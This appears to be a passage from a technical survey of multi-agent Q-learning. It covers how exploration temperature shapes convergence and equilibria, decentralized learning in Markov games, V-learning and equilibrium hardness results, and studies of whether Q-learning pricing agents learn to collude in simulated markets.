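At T = 0.5, whether the agents end up hunting mostly stag or mostly hare depends on where they start. The rest point with mostly hare disappears when T rises above about 0.73. If the agents have settled on mostly hare, raising T to 1 for long enough moves them to stag, and they keep hunting stag when T falls back to 0.5. At T = 10, they explore so much that what they have learned hardly affects their behaviour.

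Agents with different temperatures can also get stuck in games that have only one Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan found that some of these games have three rest points, two of them stable. The extra rest points exist only at intermediate temperatures and do not correspond to any Nash equilibrium.

### Games in which learning converges

Leslie and Collins proved that individual Q-learning converges to a QRE with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player team games, which they call partnership games. Their result covers the algorithm itself, with random actions and rewards, not just the differential equation.

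*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) extended the analysis of the continuous model to weighted potential games with any number of agents. A potential game has a single function φ of the joint action, called the potential. When one agent changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as φ, or by a fixed positive multiple of that amount in the weighted version. All team games are potential games, with the shared reward as φ. So is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, φ can be 0 if both agents cooperate, 1 if one defects and 3 if both defect. The potential is highest at mutual defection, so a high potential need not mean high rewards.

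The proof adds a bonus for randomness to the average potential:

Φ(x) + Σ_k T_k H(x_k), where H(x_k) = −Σ_a x_ka ln x_ka

Here H(x_k) is the entropy of agent k's policy. If all agents learn at the same speed, this sum rises along every path until they reach a rest point. If their speeds differ, the same holds for a weighted version of the sum. The agents therefore cannot cycle, because a cycle would bring the sum back to its starting value. In the game of matching letters, where the payoff for a match is 10, the sum has two peaks, one for each letter, when T is below 5. When T is above 5, it has a single peak, where both agents choose at random.

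Leonardos and Piliouras also proved a weaker result that holds for every game. If agents count entropy as part of their reward, their total regret stays below a bound that is constant over time and grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Their average behaviour therefore approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of this modified game, even though their policies may never settle. When T is low, these equilibria are approximately those of the original game.

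In *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, Donmez and Sayin (2024) extended Leslie and Collins's result to more than two agents. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a two-player game with each of several others, uses the same action in all of them and adds up the payoffs. The learners converge to a QRE if the whole game is zero-sum or has a potential. Agents who can see some of the others' actions can form beliefs about those agents and use Q-learning for the rest of their reward. In simulations with four agents and three actions each, the learners converged fastest when they could see everyone's actions and slowest when they could see none.

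### When exploration leads to a worse equilibrium

Temporary exploration helped in the stag hunt above because hunting stag was also the better choice against a partner who tossed a coin. Leonardos and Piliouras studied another stag hunt in which this is not so:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Against a partner who chooses stag or hare with equal probability, hunting stag yields 1.5 on average and hunting hare yields 1.75. Suppose both agents start out hunting stag and slowly raise their temperature T together. Until T reaches about 0.36, they still hunt stag at least 82% of the time. Just above that temperature, the rest point where they mostly hunt stag disappears, and the probability of hunting stag falls to about 2%. When T returns to zero, the agents keep hunting hare and get 1.5 each instead of 3.

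Leonardos and Piliouras proved that such gains and losses can be arbitrarily large. For any number M, a period of exploration multiplies every agent's final reward by at least M in some potential games and divides it by at least M in others. Exploration by just one agent can be enough to cause this. If the agents prefer different equilibria, as when a couple wants to spend the evening together but disagrees about where to go, the result can depend on when and how strongly each agent explores.

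They also simulated two agents with ten actions each in a random potential game. From 100 starting points, the agents first settled at various local peaks of the potential. After a period of strong exploration, all the runs ended at the highest peak. The highest peak of a potential can still be a poor outcome for the agents. In the stag hunt, it is where both hunt hare, though both would do better hunting stag.

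### How much exploration do many agents need?

High temperatures, which increase exploration, can make learning converge even in games without special structure. *Asymptotic Convergence And Performance Of Multi-agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) gives a level of exploration that guarantees convergence to a unique equilibrium in any game.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied polymatrix games in which every pair of neighbours in a network plays the same game. They proved that the continuous model converges to a unique QRE from any starting point if every agent's temperature satisfies

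T > δρ

The number δ measures how far the neighbours' interests coincide. It is the largest factor by which the sum of the two agents' payoff matrices can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game the matrices cancel, so δ = 0 and any positive temperature is enough. The number ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. It is 2 for a ring of three or more agents and N − 1 if all N agents are connected to each other.

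The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For two agents matching letters, δ = 20 and ρ = 1, so it requires a temperature above 20, although the rest point is already unique at a temperature of 5. With 100 agents, it requires a temperature above 40 on a ring and above 1,980 if everyone is connected. Part of this difference arises because an agent with more neighbours adds up more payoffs and so needs a higher temperature to explore as often.

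Leonte and colleagues also simulated the learners in discrete steps on random networks. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum, more than 150 agents converged at temperatures below 2 when each pair was connected with probability 0.05, but as few as 25 could fail to converge when that probability was 0.75. James Sanders and colleagues had earlier found that when every agent affected every other, learners with little exploration could fail to converge with as few as five agents.

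But convergence at a high temperature may be of little use, because the equilibrium can be far from any Nash equilibrium. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the study of exploration to games with several states, using actor-critic learners.

### Cycles and chaos

Independent Q-learners can cycle permanently even in a game with two players and three actions each. Sato and Crutchfield studied rock-paper-scissors with a reward or penalty for ties that could differ between the players. They set the first player's payoff for a tie to 0.5 and let memories fade by 1% per step. When the second player's payoff for a tie was 0.025, the policies settled into a repeating cycle. When it was −0.365, the policies became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grew until the paths were very different. Chaos appeared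 over a significant part of the range of payoffs they tested.

In both games, the only rest point is for each player to choose all three actions equally often. Linearising the model there shows that this point is stable if the temperature T is above about 0.09 in the first game and 0.02 in the second. When memories fade slowly, old rewards accumulate and make the differences between Q-values large, which has the same effect as a low temperature. With less exploration, the players overreact to each other and move away from the equilibrium.

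If the payoffs for a tie are 0.5 and −0.5, the game is zero-sum, but learning can still be chaotic when the players never forget. This does not contradict Leslie and Collins's theorem, because perfect memory removes the entropy term and so corresponds to T = 0.

Leslie and Collins reported in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games* (2003) that their earlier learners, like most other adaptive processes, also fail to converge in two other simple games: a many-player version of matching pennies and a version of rock-paper-scissors devised by Shapley. They later showed in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that giving the players different learning rates produces convergence in some such games.

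Leonte and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem about learning rules in which an agent's behaviour does not depend on the other agents' payoff functions. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no such rule, in the class they studied, converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Independent Q-learners, which do not know the others' payoffs, can converge in every game if they explore enough, but only to a QRE.

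### Epsilon-greedy learners

With Boltzmann exploration, a small change in the Q-values causes a small change in the policy, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent changes its behaviour abruptly when a different action comes to have the highest Q-value. *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning*, by Eduardo Gomes and Ryszard Kowalczyk (2009), showed that these abrupt changes produce different dynamics from the replicator model.

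Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, classified the behaviour of such learners in all two-player games with two actions and no tied payoffs. They let the learning rate approach zero but kept the fact that each action is updated only when the agent takes it. Their results, for which they give proof sketches, depend on whether some outcome pays both players more than the Nash equilibrium does, or more than the worst one if there are several:

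| Nash equilibria | No outcome better for both | Some outcome better for both |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed | Converges | Never converges |
| Two pure, one mixed | Converges to a pure one | Depends on the starting Q-values |
| One pure, with a dominant action | Converges | Depends on the starting Q-values |

The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs in the bottom right cell. In the version simulated, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, two learners averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 per round, far above the 1 each gets at the Nash equilibrium.

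This happens because the agents update the action they currently prefer far more often than the other one. While both prefer to cooperate, an agent earns an average of 2.85 when it cooperates and 3.85 when it defects, but it defects only 5% of the time. If its Q-value for defecting starts at 2, that value takes about 12/α rounds to exceed its Q-value for cooperating. With ε = 0.01, this takes more than ten times as long.

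Once one agent switches to defection, the other's reward for cooperating falls sharply and it starts to defect as well. The value of defecting then falls quickly because both agents do it often, while the value of cooperating is rarely updated and stays relatively high. After a period in which the advantage passes from one agent to the other, both may prefer cooperation at the same time, and the process starts again, though the pattern is chaotic and never repeats exactly.

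With these settings, the agents defect forever if both prefer to defect and their Q-values are below about 1.2. In the runs that do not converge, the share of time they spend cooperating approaches 100% as ε approaches zero.

The continuous Boltzmann model instead predicts that agents will mostly defect in the same game. Defecting always yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, so at T = 0.34 the only rest point has both agents cooperating 5% of the time and averaging about 1.10 per round. How often agents explore is therefore not enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

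### How closely the model matches the algorithm

The Boltzmann model assumes that every action's Q-value is updated equally often, that learning steps are tiny, and that rewards are exact averages. Dropping the assumption of equal updates does not move the rest points. In ordinary Q-learning, the Q-value of action a changes at the average rate αx_a(r_a − Q_a), which is zero only when Q_a = r_a, because the action's probability x_a is always positive. But the Q-values take different paths, so the agents may reach a different equilibrium from the same start, and in some games the stability of a rest point may change.

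Large learning steps can prevent convergence. In matching pennies, if the agents update both actions in every round using exact average rewards, each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √((1 − α)² + α²/T²). At T = 0.1, this factor is below 1 only if α is below about 0.02. With α = 0.1 it is about 1.35, so the players spiral outwards, although they converge in the continuous model. Galla and Farmer's *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) therefore distinguishes the discrete process from the continuous one and works out how their parameters correspond.

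The simulations by Leonte and colleagues use discrete steps but update every action with its exact average reward, so they do not test what happens when agents see only the reward of the action they took. Those rewards are noisy, and with a constant α the noise can occasionally push agents from one stable rest point to another. Individual Q-learning avoids these problems in the games where it provably converges, because its reference learning rate shrinks to zero and satisfies the Robbins-Monro conditions.

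## Can agents that see only their own rewards reach equilibrium in Markov games?

In some classes of Markov games, agents that see only the current state, their own actions and their own rewards can provably reach an equilibrium, but usually not with ordinary Q-learning. Having many states makes the problem harder because the payoffs of the stage game in each state include the value of the next state, which depends on how the agents will play there. These payoffs can therefore change as the agents learn, unlike those of a repeated matrix game.

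Suppose two players play matching pennies in state s. Two heads lead to another state s', and any other outcome ends the game. If s' is worth 0 to the matcher, both players should show heads half the time. If s' is worth 2.22 and γ is 0.9, two heads are worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 3 to the matcher, and both players should show heads only a third of the time. While the players are still learning to play in s', its value keeps changing, and so does the right way to play in s. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* that the many convergence results for repeated games therefore do not carry over to Markov games.

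### Holding policies fixed

Arslan and Yüksel (2017), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, keep ordinary Q-learning but stop the agents from changing their policies for long periods, called exploration phases. Each agent does the following:

1. It starts the phase with a deterministic baseline policy and a fresh Q-table.
2. Throughout the phase it follows the baseline, except that with a small probability ρ it picks a random action. It updates its table by the usual rule.
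3. At the end, it lists every deterministic policy whose action in each state has a Q-value within a tolerance δ of the best.
4. If the baseline is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the baseline anyway with probability λ, and switches to a random policy from the list with probability 1 − λ.

No agent changes its policy during a phase, so each agent faces a true MDP and the single-agent theorem applies. If the phase is long enough, the list contains the agent's best replies to the others' current policies.

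The probability λ, called inertia, keeps the agents from forever reacting to each other at the same moment. If two agents in the letter-matching game have chosen different letters, λ = 0.5 gives an even chance that exactly one of them switches, after which they match and stay matched.

The method works in weakly acyclic games, where some sequence of moves leads from any combination of deterministic policies to a deterministic equilibrium. In each move, one agent switches to a strictly better policy that is also a best reply. All team games are weakly acyclic. The theorem also requires that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other, and that ρ and δ are positive but small enough for the game. If every phase is long enough, the agents are at an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in each phase from some point on. If the phases also grow fast enough, the policies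 converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a Prisoner's Dilemma whose state indicates, with a 30% chance of error, whether both players cooperated in the previous round. If the players are patient enough and the error rate is low enough, this game has two deterministic equilibria. In one, both always defect, and in the other, both cooperate whenever the state indicates mutual cooperation. The table shows how often the agents were at an equilibrium over 1,000 phases, and how often their policies matched those of agents that computed exact best replies:

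| Steps per phase | At an equilibrium | Same policies as exact best replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With 1,000 steps per phase, the learners were nearly always at an equilibrium, but often not the one reached by exact best replies. A few early errors were probably enough to lead them to the other equilibrium.

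In the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, which has no deterministic equilibrium, agents using exploration phases would never settle.

In a team game they do settle, but perhaps on a poor equilibrium, such as (b, b) in the climbing game. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, address this by having each agent record how well its recent policies did. The agent uses the best recent score to estimate what it could achieve, and explores other policies when its current one falls short of that estimate. In the climbing game, agents that had recently earned 11 would explore again if they were earning only 7. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that the method leads to an optimal joint policy in team games, even when rewards and transitions are random. For convergence with probability 1, someone must also set the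 target level in advance, at a value that separates the optimal policies from all others.

Exploration phases also require some coordination, because all agents have to hold their policies fixed at the same time.

### Learning values more slowly than Q-values

Sayin and colleagues let both players of a zero-sum game adjust their policies at every step. Each player i keeps a Q-value for each of its own actions in each state, and also a separate estimate V_i(s) of each state's value. On the nth visit to s, the player chooses a_i by Boltzmann exploration, which gives that action some probability π_i(a_i | s), and makes two updates:

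Q_i(s, a_i) ← Q_i(s, a_i) + min{1, αₙ / π_i(a_i | s)} · [ r_i + γ V_i(s') − Q_i(s, a_i) ]

V_i(s) ← V_i(s) + βₙ [ Σ_b π_i(b | s) Q_i(s, b) − V_i(s) ]

The first update is the individual Q-learning of Leslie and Collins, with the value of the next state added to the reward. The second update moves the state's value towards what the player currently expects to earn there. The rate βₙ shrinks faster than αₙ, so the state values eventually change much more slowly than the Q-values.

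If the values did not change, the players would face a fixed matrix game in each state, and individual Q-learning would bring them close to its equilibrium. The slow update of V_i then acts like a step of Shapley's value iteration, which shrinks the error by the factor γ. Because the players estimate their values separately, V₁(s) and V₂(s) need not add up to zero during learning, so the stage games are not exactly zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues proved that the games become zero-sum in the limit.

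The theorem has two versions. If some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, and the temperature falls to a small positive number, the value estimates end up close to the equilibrium values. If the players have some chance of reaching every state whatever they do, the temperature can fall slowly to zero, and the estimates converge to the equilibrium values. The players' policies, averaged over time, then approach a Nash equilibrium. A player using the method also learns a best reply if its opponent settles on a fixed policy that tries every action.

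A player does not need to know that the game is zero-sum, or even that it has an opponent. But the theorem does not establish how many steps learning takes, and the two step sizes can take a long time to separate. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues used αₙ = 1/n^0.9 and βₙ = 1/n, so after a million visits to a state, βₙ is still a quarter of αₙ. The error left at a positive temperature can also be large when the horizon is long. With three actions per player, rewards of at most 1 and a final temperature of 0.001, their bound on this error is about 0.5 at γ = 0.9, where no value exceeds 10, and about 44 at γ = 0.99, where no value exceeds 100. The simulations, on a game with five states and γ = 0.6, were consistent with the theorem.

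### V-learning

V-learning drops Q-values altogether. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, introduced it for zero-sum games, and Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, extended it to general-sum games with any number of agents. They study episodes of L steps without discounting. For each state s and step h, an agent keeps one value V_h(s) and a policy π_h(· | s). On the nth visit it draws an action from the policy, observes r and s', and updates

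V_h(s) ← (1 − αₙ) V_h(s) + αₙ [ r + V_{h+1}(s') + bₙ ]

with the result capped at the highest total reward still possible. The learning rate αₙ is the same as in the optimistic Q-learning described earlier for a single agent, and the bonus bₙ serves the same purpose.

Since there is no table of action values, the agent needs another way to improve its policy. It runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each state and step, and after each visit gives that algorithm the loss

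[ L − r − V_{h+1}(s') ] / L

for the action it took. If L = 10, the reward is 1 and the next state is worth 6, the loss is 0.3. A typical algorithm of this kind divides the loss by the probability of the action, adds up these numbers for each action, and then favours the actions with low totals. An action with probability 0.1 would get 0.3/0.1 = 3 added to its total, because the agent observes its loss only one time in ten.

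V-learning needs only a no-regret guarantee, which means that no fixed action would have done much better in hindsight. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the losses, so it also holds when the losses change because other agents are learning or because the estimates for the next state are changing. The convergence proof for Q-learning instead needs targets whose averages depend only on the Q-table.

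If all agents run V-learning independently, the number of episodes they need for an error of at most ε is, ignoring logarithmic factors, of order

- L⁵|S|A/ε² for a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, or a coarse correlated equilibrium in a general-sum game
- L⁵|S|A²/ε² for a correlated equilibrium

where A is the number of actions of the agent that has the most. The best earlier bound for finding coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum games was of order L⁴|S|²A₁A₂⋯Aₙ/ε², which multiplies the action counts of all n agents. The table compares the bounds for 100 states, 10 steps, 10 actions per agent and ε = 1, which is 10% of the highest possible total reward. As before, the numbers leave out constants and logarithms.

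| Agents | Joint actions | V-learning, coarse correlated | V-learning, correlated | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹³ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The equilibrium is a mixture of all the agents' past policies, not the policy they follow when training ends. Playing it resembles the card game in Watkins and Dayan's proof. The agents first pick a past episode at random. When they reach state s at step h, they go through the visits to s at that step before the chosen episode, starting with the most recent. For each visit, they toss a biased coin whose probability of heads is that visit's learning rate, and they stop at the first heads. They then play the policies they used at that visit, and its episode becomes the chosen episode for the next step.

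In a general-sum game, all agents need the same random seed for these tosses so that they replay the same visits, which correlates their actions. They can train without communicating, but they must receive the seed before they play. They also have to store their policies from the whole of training, which takes far less memory than a joint table when there are many agents, but more when there are few.

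### Why finding a stationary equilibrium is hard

V-learning's success seems to conflict with *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022), which proved that computing even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of a Markov game is PPAD-hard if the policy must be stationary. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast general algorithm. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is one of the hardest problems in the class. The hardness result for Markov games contrasts with matrix games, where a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to find by linear programming.

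The hard games have two players who never move in the same state, and γ is only 1/2. The players therefore have no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. Each state offers two actions, so a stationary policy gives the probability of choosing the second action in each state. Daskalakis and colleagues chose the rewards and transitions so that, in equilibrium, these probabilities satisfy the equations of a circuit whose gates are small groups of states. Finding an equilibrium therefore means solving the circuit, which is known to be PPAD-hard. Zinkevich and colleagues' two-state game has a similar dependence between the probabilities in different states.

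Finding an equilibrium that holds from every starting state is hard even if the allowed error is a fixed constant. If the equilibrium only has to hold on average over the starting states, the proof of hardness for a constant error relies on an unproved conjecture. Without it, the proof requires the allowed error to shrink as the number of states grows.

The hardness result and the guarantee for V-learning are compatible because V-learning's policy is not stationary. An agent's action in a state depends on the step and on the earlier coin tosses. If the policy may depend on the step, an equilibrium is easy to compute from a known model by working backwards. At the last step, every state is an ordinary matrix game with known payoffs, which linear programming can solve. The solutions give the values needed for the step before, and so on. With γ = 1/2, less than 1% of the possible value lies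 beyond the first seven steps, so one can treat the seventh step as the last and lose little. A stationary policy cannot be computed this way because it has no last step to start from. It must use the same action probabilities on every visit to a state, and those probabilities affect the future values that determine whether they are a good response.

| What the policy may depend on | With a known model | Learning from experience |
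|---|---|---|
| State only | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| State and step | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Earlier states and shared random draws as well | Polynomial | Polynomial, by V-learning |

Daskalakis and colleagues also gave the first learning algorithm for the middle row that needs a number of episodes that does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. It trains the last step first and works backwards, so the values of later steps are fixed while the agents learn an earlier one. It stores policies that reached the states it needs and replays them to return there. Its bound is of order L¹⁰|S|³A/ε³ episodes, or 10¹⁷ in the example above, compared with 10⁸ for V-learning. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) later added a similar replay of old policies to V-learning, so that it too produces policies of this kind, and extended the method to function approximation.

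*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when the players don't take turns. The result holds for games with two players and two actions each, in which one player controls all the transitions and both affect the rewards. Yet in the same games, no-regret learning efficiently finds an equilibrium if the players may draw one shared random seed at the start and use it to choose a stationary policy for the whole game. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring the players' shared recommendations to depend only on the current state.

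PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result, and some stationary equilibria are easy to learn in practice. In *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020) ran a no-regret algorithm in each state and updated the Q-values with an average over the current policy, as in Expected Sarsa. They proved that the average Q-values converge to Q* in an MDP. In experiments with NoSDE games, where value iteration cycles, some versions of the method converged to the stationary equilibrium. This does not contradict Zinkevich and colleagues' theorem, because the no-regret algorithms store more than the current Q-values. But Kash and colleagues did not prove convergence for Markov games, and in the basic version of their method, the agent sees the value of every action at each update, not only the one it took.

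### Independent policy gradients

If each agent changes its policy only slightly at each step, exploration phases may not be necessary. This idea works well in Markov potential games, which Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, define by a single function Φ of the joint policy. It works like the potential of a matrix game, but for values instead of immediate rewards:

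V_i(π_i', π₋ᵢ) − V_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(π_i', π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π_i, π₋ᵢ)

In independent policy-gradient learning, each agent adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own value fastest. In a potential game, changing its policy in that direction also raises Φ fastest. When all agents take small steps at once, they therefore increase Φ together, although each adjusts its policy only to raise its own value. According to Jordan and Kamgarpour, several independent learning algorithms provably reach Nash equilibria in these games without coordination, even with many players.

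Like exploration phases, such methods can settle on a poor equilibrium. It can also be hard to tell whether a game has a potential, because a change of policy affects which states the agents visit later. It is easier to check whether the rewards at each step have a potential. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that this is enough for the game to have a potential if each agent has its own part of the state, which the others' actions do not affect. They proved that agents in such games can learn an approximate equilibrium without seeing the full state if old observations soon become irrelevant.

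Zero-sum games are harder for policy gradients because the players are not maximizing the same function. A 2020 analysis shows that independent policy gradients can still work in these games, but its two players have to learn in different ways, which Sayin and colleagues regard as a hidden form of coordination. The analysis also assumes that the players reach the important states often enough, whereas V-learning explores by itself.

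### Kant-Q

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, November 2026) recovers the single-agent convergence proof by having agents learn from only some of the steps. It applies to symmetric games, in which all agents have the same actions and exchanging two agents' actions exchanges their rewards. Each agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action, but Q_i(s, a) now estimates the value of everyone playing a in state s. After each step, the agent finds out whether all the others chose the same action as it did. If so, it makes the usual Q-learning update, and otherwise it leaves the table unchanged.

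Every update then uses a sample from an MDP in which choosing action a means that all agents play a. The rewards and transitions of this MDP do not depend on any agent's policy. The other agents affect when an agent updates its table but not the average of its targets, and Tsitsiklis's theorem allows them to affect the timing. If the agents keep trying every common action in every state and the learning rates meet the usual conditions, all their tables converge to the same Q*.

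The greedy policy for Q* is the best deterministic policy that all agents could share. The economist John Roemer calls this a simple Kantian equilibrium, and it need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simple Kantian equilibrium is mutual cooperation. In a repeated version where each agent saw the previous round, Kant-Q learned to cooperate, while independent Q-learning and Friend-Q learned to defect. The independent learners explored on half of all steps, far more than the epsilon-greedy learners that Wunder and colleagues found to cooperate much of the time.

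When there are many agents, they rarely all happen to choose the same action. Bharadwaj and colleagues simulated a fishery in which agents choose among eight catch sizes each month. If five agents explore independently half the time, Kant-Q updates an action that none of them currently prefers about once in a million visits to a state. The researchers therefore gave all agents the same random seed, so that they explore in step. After a million training steps with the shared seed, groups of 5 and 200 Kant-Q agents both kept the lake healthy for the full 12 months and caught 120 tons per agent, the best possible result for a shared policy. Independent Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. Kant-Q with independent exploration also overfished, and five agents caught only 50 tons each.

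Kant-Q cannot represent any plan in which the agents have to act differently. If the letter-matching game instead gave a reward of 10 for choosing different letters, every table entry would converge to 0. Kant-Q can fail even in the original game, because A and B have equal values and small differences between the agents' tables can lead them to choose different letters. The theorem guarantees matching greedy actions only when each state has a single best action.

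The agents also need to know whether the others acted alike, which they cannot tell from their own rewards alone, and they must all use the same method. Against an opponent that always defects, a Kant-Q agent never updates its entry for cooperation, so whether it keeps cooperating depends on that entry's random initial value.

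## Do Q-learning agents learn to collude?

Independent Q-learners that set prices in simulated markets often end up charging more than the competitive price. Researchers dispute whether this is collusion, because economists do not use that word for high prices alone. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. A colluding firm keeps its price high because undercutting its rival would provoke a response that costs it more than the cut would earn. A firm that keeps its price high only because it has not noticed that a cut would be profitable is making a mistake rather than colluding.

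### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to pricing

Two firms that each choose between a high and a low price usually face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. In 1996 Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had Q-learners that remembered recent moves play this game repeatedly. The learners all found the best reply to a fixed tit-for-tat player, but had more difficulty against other learners. They did best with longer memories and longer periods of exploration. In 1999 Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart applied Q-learning to two competing sellers. Looking ahead made the sellers more profitable and reduced or ended the price wars that short-sighted sellers fell into.

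In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, which raised prices. But the effect was even larger when the firms were short-sighted and had no memory, so they could not have been deterring each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the learners' strategies as well as their prices.

They gave three reasons for studying Q-learning, although little is known about the software that firms use. Computer scientists use Q-learning widely, it has only a few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and it shares its basic design with more advanced programs such as those that play Atari games.

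### A simulated duopoly

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / ( e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 )

with μ = 0.25, and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. In the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. To maximise their joint profit, they would charge 1.925 and earn 0.3375 each.

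The learners choose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each firm's table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. Remembering these prices lets a firm punish a price cut. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.15. Exploration is epsilon-greedy with ε = e^(−βt) in period t, where β is 0.000004, so ε falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

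Calvano and colleagues ended a run when neither firm's greedy policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs reached this point, typically after between 400,000 and several million periods, depending on β. They measured success by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint maximum:

Δ = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223)

The average over 1,000 runs was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm. It stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of α and β. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

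The firms' profits depended on both memory and patience. Without memory, the firms earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone could explain. When the firms were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the grid could explain up to 12 percentage points of that.

To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues took the final policies and forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The other firm then cut its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the undercutting firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

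### Is the price war a punishment?

A price war after a forced cut does not prove that the firms are colluding, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed by reducing the market to two prices, 1.925 and 1.473:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 0.3375, 0.3375 | 0.1180, 0.3679 |
| **Low** | 0.3679, 0.1180 | 0.2229, 0.2229 |

Suppose each firm charges the low price only in the period after firm 1 has undercut firm 2. If someone forces firm 1 to undercut once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Firm 1 gains 0.0304 from the cut and loses 0.1146 a period later, so it appears to have been punished.

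But firm 1 never reacts when firm 2 undercuts. Firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375. Prices stay high only because firm 2 has not discovered this.

With two prices and one period of memory, each firm has only 16 possible strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could find every equilibrium. In one, both firms always charge the low price. In another, both use grim trigger, which charges the high price until someone undercuts and the low price forever after. In the third, both use win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. After an undercut, both Pavlov players charge the low price once and then return to the high one. Neither can gain by undercutting if γ is above about 0.27.

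In 1,000 simulations with γ = 0.95, both firms ended up playing Pavlov in 41% of runs, grim trigger in 2.4% and always-low in 3.6%. In the other 53%, their final strategies did not form an equilibrium. By the end, both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria.

The 41% figure also shows that Q-learners can learn to collude in the strict sense. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can converge to the Pavlov strategy, and reports similar behaviour in deep Q-learning.

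With 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list. But a rival with a fixed policy turns the market into an MDP with 225 states, so one can compute the best reply to it exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, did this for 1,024 pairs of learners trained in the same market. They found that:

- A forced one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original experiment.
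- A forced price rise also made the rival cut its price, in 94% of pairs.
- In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same long-run pattern from all 225 states.
- The best reply to the rival earned 17.5% more than the learner's own policy on average, and in all but one pair at least one firm could have gained by switching to it.

Calvano and colleagues had also found that prices nearly always recovered from any starting point, but they took this as a sign that the firms had learned to restart cooperation. They argued that a purely mechanical return would not explain why, after a small forced cut, both firms cut their prices further before raising them again. The response to price rises is also inconclusive, because a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the usual prices.

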